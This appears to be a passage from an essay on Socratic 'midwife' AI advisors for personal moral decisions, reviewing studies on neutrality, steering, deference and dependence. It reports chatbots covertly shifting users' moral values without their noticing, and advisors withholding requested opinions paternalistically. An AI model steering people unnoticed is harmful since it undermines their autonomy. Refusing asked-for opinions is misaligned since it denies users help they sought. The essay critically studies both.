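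This is close to Gerald Dworkin's test, and it seems to allow Claude to give Maya an opinion if she would stand by her decision to ask for one. It is harder to apply than a rule about certain types of question because Claude would have to guess what she would endorse. The people who donated their chat logs to Cheng and colleagues often misjudged their own AI use until they saw the totals.

### Whether questions can be neutral

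In the example, the assistant asked Maya about a cousin who left. It could just as reasonably have asked about a neighbour who stayed with her mother and was glad she had. The first question makes leaving look permissible, while the second makes staying look worthwhile. Either way, Maya would feel that she had reached the conclusion herself. Rossi points out that such influence may be especially hard to recognise, because questions seem less directive than statements. Maya can disagree with a chatbot that says "You should stay", but a question about her cousin doesn't state a view for her to dispute.

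Lara and Deckers expect people to be prouder of decisions they reach through questioning, and more likely to act on them, because the decisions are their own. If the questions were slanted, the same pride would make people more likely to act on the decision they had been steered toward.

Lara would let SocrAI learn from experience how to question people. It might learn, for example, that following a mistaken argument to its conclusion works better than pointing out the mistake at once. Lara sees little danger in this, since the assistant's only goal is a better argument and it has no conclusion to promote. But the danger depends on what the designers reward. An assistant rewarded when people concede could become good at winning concessions, including from people who were right.

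Designers could reduce the problem by making the assistant ask questions in pairs, so that Maya would hear about both the cousin and the neighbour. They could also have it ask similar groups of people the same questions in different orders. If the groups reached different conclusions, that would reveal steering that no individual user could have noticed.

Even an assistant with perfectly balanced questions would need standards for judging the replies. Lara says SocrAI would be neutral about substantive values, such as loyalty or freedom, but committed to procedural ones, such as consistency, clarity and respect for evidence. Lara argues that these procedural standards are not empty, because many widely accepted moral positions would fail them. But the standards become less neutral in effect as they rule out more positions.

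Some of the tests also rest on moral assumptions. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to notice when someone justifies one action by everybody's happiness and another by respect for a person regardless of happiness, and then to ask for a further criterion that reconciles the two. Philosophers who believe in several basic duties would reject that request. They think loyalty to a father and fairness to oneself can both matter without any higher principle to rank them, and that a person has to judge each case. An assistant that treated the lack of such a principle as a gap in Maya's reasoning would be taking sides in an old dispute.

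Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone's beliefs and interests equal consideration. Maya is asking how much more she owes her father than she owes other people. A defender could reply that an impartial observer might approve of everyone taking special care of their own parents. That reply has merit, but Maya would then have to justify her love for her father by a general rule, and she may reasonably think it needs no such justification.

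The choice of values can also bias the outcome. For their test, Galatolo and colleagues took values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory whose original list was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Most of these give Maya reasons to stay, and none obviously covers her wish for a life of her own. Galatolo and colleagues say the assistant should be able to work with other values supplied by "relevant moral authorities", but Maya would want to know who those authorities were.

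An assistant therefore probably can't be completely neutral. But one that asks Maya to be consistent still leaves her far more room to decide for herself than one that tells her to stay. Its designers can also state its standards openly so that she can reject them, which she can't do if the assistant presents them as plain logic.

### One interlocutor and a community

People usually work out moral questions with other people. In *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), the philosophers Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels therefore argue that designers should consider the whole system in which people engage with one another morally, not only one user and one machine. They accept the idea of a Socratic interlocutor but want several, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. For Maya, a Confucian interlocutor might start from what children owe their parents, and a Stoic one might ask what she can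 control.

Several voices would make it harder for one set of assumptions to be mistaken for common sense. They would help less if one model produced them all, since each might reflect the model's idea of a tradition more than the tradition itself. And none of the voices would have to live with Maya's decision. Her aunt can be hurt by it, remind her of it next year, or change her own mind after hearing Maya's reasons, and her father can tell Maya she has misunderstood what he wants.

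Lara partly concedes this. People put up with Socratic questioning in a classroom partly because they feel part of a shared inquiry, and Lara doubts that they could feel this with a machine. But a machine is more patient, is always available, and may suit people who are too shy or irritable to argue with a teacher. It could also direct Maya back to her family, as it did when it asked what her father would say. A midwife advisor is easier to defend if its conversations often lead users to talk to another person.

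### People who are hurt by questions, and people who need answers

Good questioning can be unpleasant. Lara admits that SocrAI would confuse people and lead many to abandon views they had held for years. Lara thinks a more examined life may compensate them, but concludes that only people who already value such a life to some extent will be willing to take part. If so, the assistant would mostly attract people who already reflect, and those who defer without thinking would use other tools.

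Questioning could be worse for people who doubt themselves. Someone who already feels unable to decide may hear "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" as proof that they shouldn't try. They could also learn, out of shame, to hide their real reasons and offer ones that sound better. Maya might never admit that she wants to escape if she expects the next question to expose her. Talking privately with a machine may lessen the shame, since nobody is watching. The assistant could also begin with something the person has already worked out well, as Socrates did with Theaetetus.

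The assistant should not question everyone. Rossi accepts that people sometimes need information, direct advice or a clear answer, and that a machine that met every request with a question would soon frustrate them. If Maya writes that her father has fallen and is talking nonsense, the assistant should tell her to call an ambulance. If she asks what a power of attorney is, it should explain. If she has thought a decision through and wants an opinion, withholding it for her own good may be paternalistic.

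Socrates, Plato's midwife, also sent some people to other teachers, such as Prodicus, when he thought they had no idea to deliver. None of the six functions Lara and Deckers describe includes such referrals. A chatbot could tell Maya that a dementia nurse would know more about her father's next two years, or that a lawyer should read the contract. It would still have to work out which kind of help she needed, and asking her would be the quickest way.

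## Whether the midwife design prevents the harms

Lara wants a Socratic assistant to make people better at deciding for themselves. To test this, researchers would have to give people facing real decisions either a midwife advisor or one that gives verdicts, with both supplying the same facts. Without the verdict-giving advisor, they could not separate the effect of the questions from the effect of talking a problem over. Some weeks later, they would test everyone's unaided judgment on new cases and check how often people had gone back to an advisor, and for what. They would also ask how satisfied people were, because dissatisfied users might leave a midwife advisor for a chatbot that just answers, and the design could not protect them then.

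No published trial seems to have done all of this. Researchers have scored Socratic replies without involving users, asked people which replies they prefer, and tested questioning chatbots on career choices and political opinions. The best evidence on what people can do unaided afterwards comes from maths lessons.

### Scoring a Socratic persona

In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) gave five language models four personas each. The Socratic persona asks probing questions and refuses direct answers. The guardian angel comforts the user, and the rational counsellor works through costs, benefits and principles. The virtue exemplar mixes questions, care and analysis to suit the situation.

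The researchers gave each model six dilemmas in each persona, including one about an employee who has discovered fraud at work and one about a user who fears they can no longer decide anything without AI. They supplied the user's side of every conversation, which had three turns: the dilemma, an expression of doubt or distress, and the question of what the model would choose in the user's place. This produced 360 replies (5 × 4 × 6 × 3).

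Raters scored the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and relationship building. Wu and colleagues then multiplied each persona's mean score, *M*, by a "balance" of 1 − *s*/*M*, where *s* is the standard deviation of its six averages. This is simpler than it looks:

final score = *M* × (1 − *s*/*M*) = *M* − *s*

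The formula just subtracts the unevenness from the mean.

| Persona | Mean (*M*) | Unevenness (*s*) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.950 | 1.351 | 4.599 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 1.053 | 4.864 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 0.276 | 5.363 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 0.897 | 3.125 |

The Socratic persona has the highest mean but comes third once the formula penalises uneven profiles, and the winner depends on the size of that penalty. If the formula subtracted only a quarter of *s*, the guardian angel would win with 5.654, ahead of the Socratic persona's 5.612 and the virtue exemplar's 5.570. Some penalty is reasonable, since an advisor that questions brilliantly but ignores distress could hurt people. But nothing in the study shows that a point of unevenness does as much damage as a one-point drop in the mean.

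The scoring criteria also favour the midwife design. A reply gets top marks for autonomy if it tells users that only they can decide, and top marks for neutrality if it turns the question back on them even when they ask for an opinion. Refusing to give an opinion when asked can be paternalistic, so it is odd to reward it without qualification. A model that follows its Socratic instructions will score well on both qualities whether or not it helps anyone.

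Two people rated about a fifth of the conversations together, and the principal researcher rated the rest alone. The transcripts had no labels, but a reply made up of questions is easy to recognise as Socratic. The two raters agreed least about the Socratic persona, with a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.81 for the virtue exemplar. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The study is reasonable evidence that current models can be made to converse in the way the midwife design requires. It included no users, so it doesn't show whether anybody would judge better after such conversations.

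### Whether people want less direction

Developers can make a chatbot less directive fairly easily. Cheng and colleagues tried two methods on messages that had originally received directive replies. The first was to add a sentence telling the model that the user wanted to work the matter out themselves, which reduced directive replies in both commercial and open models. Telling the model that the user wanted to learn had a smaller effect, and telling it to think about the user's long-term goals did not reliably help. The second method, further training on less directive replies, worked about as well as adding the sentence about working the matter out.

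The training lowered the replies' rated quality, but people were nearly evenly split between the old and new replies. Each of 198 people judged ten pairs. Those who picked the reply they preferred chose the less directive one 46% of the time, and those asked to choose as if they wanted to reach their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time.

People's goals made a difference of only about seven percentage points. Even those who were supposed to want help with their own thinking chose the directive reply nearly half the time. The reported significance test seems to treat each person's ten choices as independent, which overstates the evidence that 53% differs from an even split. But the participants were reading about strangers' problems, and the replies came from small models, so a better model might ask better questions.

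The 52 people who donated their chat logs also said how they would like an AI system to respond to personal questions. Of these, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. They answered after seeing charts of their own use, with labels that were unflattering to people who ask for decisions, so the survey may undercount those who prefer to be told. One donor hoped to work with models "through conversations and questions instead of just straight up giving me answers".

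Forty-six of the 52 wanted at least as much help with their own judgment as direction, which a developer could read as support for a midwife design. But 30 of them also wanted at least as much direction as help, so these answers give little support to an advisor that only asks questions.

### Questions about work and politics

The trial closest to Maya's situation asked people to choose between professional success and work-life balance for the next five years. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) divided 80 people into four groups. One group wrote in a blank text box. The others talked to a chatbot that asked questions, one that gave advice, or one that did both and drew on expert knowledge. Raters then judged how deeply each person had reflected, without knowing which version that person had used.

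People reflected most with the chatbot that combined informed questions and advice. Questions alone did less well, which makes sense because somebody who knows nothing about dementia can ask Maya how she feels, but would not think to ask whether her father can still take part in the decision. With 20 people in each group, the trial could detect only fairly large differences. A person can also reflect at length in a conversation without judging any better the following week.

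The same researchers then released a questioning advisor for people considering graduate school, and collected 223 conversations. Most users expected direct answers. Those who kept expecting them often found the advisor less helpful, and engaged about half as much as those who went along with its questions. People who enjoy questions were presumably more likely to go along with them, so this does not show that the others would have benefited from doing the same.

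A much larger experiment measured what people did after their conversation with a chatbot had ended. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans in 391 anonymous groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, such as whether people should have to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for those on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered the same three questions in writing, without a chatbot. The rest watched an unrelated video.

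The groups then held their discussions without AI. A language model scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their positions and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had written their answers. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed.

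This is some of the best evidence for the midwife design, because people had to reason for themselves in the discussion that followed. It also suggests that a list of good questions cannot replace someone who responds to the answers. But the discussion came minutes after the chatbot and covered the same policy, so the participants may have been well prepared rather than more skilled. Li and colleagues also didn't test a chatbot that gave an opinion and defended it, which might have prepared people just as well.

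Enríquez (2025), in *Beyond argumentation*, ran two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in which a Socratic chatbot asked people to set out the arguments for their own position on subjects such as abortion and gun control. People with extreme views became more moderate and gave more to causes across the party divide. Their arguments did not improve, and their views seem to have shifted because they considered other perspectives more. A month later, some of the change had lasted, but their views on other issues had barely changed.

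*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) suggests, based on results like these, that guided reflection may matter more than superior arguments. The experiments cannot show this because they compared the Socratic chatbot with reflective writing, help with emotions and grammar correction, but not with a chatbot that argued. Moderation is also a doubtful measure of good judgment. If Maya is certain that she must not deceive her father about her plans, an advisor that moved her towards the middle would make her judgment worse.

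### Hints and answers in maths lessons

Teachers have long faced a version of this problem, because a pupil who gets the answer may learn less than one who gets a hint. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised maths in one of three ways. One group had an ordinary chat interface, another had a tutor that drew on their teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only the usual resources, such as the textbook. All of them later took a test without AI. The table shows the first two groups' results relative to the third, as reported in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

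| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | about the same |

This trial has much of what the research on moral advice lacks: a group whose AI gave answers, a group without AI and a test that everyone took without help. The hints prevented most of the harm. Students who had them did extremely well during practice, but no better on the test than students who had practised with a textbook. If Maya reasons impressively in conversation with a midwife advisor, that is therefore weak evidence that she could reason as well without it.

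The comparison with moral advice is limited in several ways, mostly because moral questions have no answer key. The tutor's designers knew the solution to each problem and could write hints that led to it. To write such hints for Maya, a designer would first have to decide whether she should go, and the hints would then lead her to the designer's answer. A maths teacher also has correct answers to mark the test against. Another limit is that the students were still learning the material, so their lower scores mean that they learned less. This supports Mill's claim about missed practice more than his claim that people lose judgment they already have.

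The temptation to rely on the chatbot probably does carry over to moral advice. Bastani and colleagues report that students used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". Someone who is tired and upset about her father has at least as much reason to do so as a teenager solving equations, and she won't face an exam that could make her regret it.

Essays are closer to moral questions, since people can argue well for different conclusions. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) built a Socratic tutor called MAIKE, which looks for weak points in a student's essay and asks about them. They randomly assigned 65 secondary school students in Switzerland to either MAIKE or a simpler chatbot, and asked them to write about whether AI changes what it means to learn.

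Students using MAIKE spent 56% of their messages on ideas, compared with 44% for students using the simpler chatbot, but their essays did not improve more often. Among the 62 students in the main analysis, 40% improved their essays with MAIKE and 41% with the simpler chatbot. Three essays got worse, all in the comparison group, though all three would fall in that group by chance about one time in eight. Neither chatbot would supply answers or write any of the essay, so the trial cannot show what effect withholding answers has.

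Two teachers scored the trial's essays on five qualities, but Favero and colleagues had to drop two of the qualities because the teachers agreed no better than chance. One was how fairly an essay dealt with opposing views, which is about as close as an essay comes to moral judgment. Raters assessing how well people like Maya judge new cases would probably have the same difficulty agreeing.

A planned study has a better design for detecting a lasting benefit. In *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI*, Degen (2025) proposed comparing a Socratic tutor with an ordinary chatbot among about 80 trainee biology teachers in Germany, who would learn to write research questions over a semester. Degen predicted that the Socratic group would write worse questions than the others while they had help, but better ones on a new topic afterwards. We should expect the same pattern from a successful midwife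 advisor, so a trial that stopped when the conversation ended could easily lead researchers to favour the less helpful design.

### Lost practice and lost understanding

On Mill's view, the midwife design should help because Maya does the weighing herself. The maths trial gives this some support, since people who have to work out the answer keep more of the skill than people who are given it. But the trial gives no reason to think that they end up with more skill than people who never used AI. Questions are probably an improvement if Maya would otherwise have asked for a verdict, but they may add nothing if she would otherwise have thought it through on her own.

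An advisor that asks questions can also take over some of the noticing that people still do when they ask for a verdict. A midwife advisor asks Maya who else is affected, what her father would say and whether the start date could move. She practises answering these questions, but the advisor thought of them. After a year, she might weigh considerations very well and still overlook her father's feelings about his house unless someone asks about them.

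A suitable test would give people a new case without prompts and record what they bring up. The small effect on untreated issues in Enríquez's experiments is mildly discouraging. But those experiments tracked people's opinions, and someone could learn to look for other perspectives without changing their mind about voter ID.

The evidence on understanding is more favourable. Li and colleagues found that people who talked to the chatbot justified their positions in more depth than those who answered the same questions in writing. Favero and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and others, in which people spotted flawed reasoning more accurately when an AI system framed its feedback as a question than when it explained the flaw. People who find a flaw this way are doing some of what Hills means by understanding, since they work out the reason themselves.

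Her definition also requires them to apply the reason elsewhere. After a midwife conversation, Maya should be able to see without help that her worry about her father living alone also bears on whether he should keep driving. Researchers have not yet tested whether people can do this with moral questions. For now, the evidence that questions produce moral understanding is what people say during or just after a conversation, when the reasons are fresh.

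### Unnoticed deference and steering

An advisor that gives no verdicts leaves users with less to defer to, but they can still defer to what they think it is hinting at. If the assistant asks Maya three times whether she has talked to her father, she may stay because she thinks it wants her to. Her chat log would contain no request for a decision, and she would probably say she had decided for herself.

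Researchers could test whether an advisor's questions steer users toward an answer by asking users afterwards which option, if any, they thought it was recommending. If most named the same option, the questions conveyed a recommendation, even if the designers didn't intend one. If users named different options or had no idea, that would be some evidence that the questions hadn't steered them.

Advisors can also influence people who do not try to guess their hidden views. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that three language models withheld recommendations and left the decision to participants. With all three models, participants' value priorities still shifted on average towards a more personal focus. Participants rated the conversations favourably, and their ratings did not reflect the shift. The shift was temporary, and the dilemmas were not the participants' own. But even a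 temporary shift could affect Maya's decision if it makes her care a little more about her own plans on the evening she replies to the employer.

People are poor judges of whether a chatbot is influencing them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and other scenarios with a chatbot that had no such instructions. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise that it was trying to persuade them, and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The persuasive chatbot was directive, so this result is weak evidence of how strongly questions steer people. But because participants did not notice the persuasion, a designer cannot establish that an advisor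 is neutral by asking users whether it felt neutral.

Li and colleagues offer more reassuring evidence. By the end of their experiment, people who had talked to the questioning chatbot had changed their opinions about as much as everyone else, and in the same direction, but they tended to do so earlier. Before the discussion, 30% had shifted their rating, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. The researchers accept that these early shifts could reflect either good thinking or steering. Participants then had a discussion with two other people, which may have evened out the differences. Maya might go from the chatbot to her email without talking to anyone else.

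The midwife design probably makes open deference rarer, but it may make the remaining influence harder to see. That is a mixed result for Gerald Dworkin, who wants people to be able to reflect on what moves them, since a verdict is easy to identify as an influence. Designers could partly offset this by showing users which considerations the assistant raised and which it left out.

### Dependence on the questioner

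Maya could also come to depend on the questions, even if she makes every decision herself. None of these trials followed users of a questioning advisor long enough to see whether this happens. The students who had hints did as well as the others once the hints were gone, which is an encouraging result for their skill. The result is less informative about their confidence, because they had to take the test whether or not they felt ready.

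Enríquez found that people felt as much in control after Socratic dialogue as after the other tasks. But the dialogue had the most effect on people who already had little confidence in their opinions. These people are also the most likely to return for reassurance, so a finding about the average user might not apply to them. The chatbot that challenged people for three weeks is another reason for caution, because people asked it for judgments as often as they asked the flattering one.

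Degen's protocol suggests a way to measure whether users are outgrowing an advisor. In each session, students write a research question before getting any help and improve it afterwards. Degen expected the gap between the two versions to shrink over the semester as the first attempts got better. A midwife advisor could likewise ask Maya for her own decision and reasons before asking its other questions. If those questions still change her mind as often after a year as they did in the first week, she has not learned to ask them herself. If they rarely change her mind but she keeps coming back, she may be seeking permission.

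### Questions first, then an opinion

Several of these results favour a mixed design. People reflected most with the chatbot that combined questions and advice, the largest group of donors wanted a balance, and even in the persona study the winning persona combined approaches. An advisor that asks a few questions and then gives its view on request would also largely avoid the charge of paternalism.

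Whether a mixture would keep the benefits depends on what people do while they wait for the answer. If Maya knows a verdict is coming, she may type "not sure" until it arrives. Asking her to commit to a judgment first would at least make her form one. She could still defer afterwards, since many of the people in Wolff's experiment who had already decided changed their minds when the advice went against them. But she would have practised making a judgment, and she could compare her reasons with the advisor's.

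A mixture may also protect more people than a stricter design because more of them would keep using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a purely Socratic advisor halved some harm among the people who kept using it, but 60% of users left for a chatbot that gave verdicts. The harm would fall by 20% overall. A mixed advisor that cut the harm by only a third, but lost only a tenth of its users, would reduce it by 30%. No trial has measured the real numbers, but the example shows why researchers should count the people who leave as well as test those who stay.
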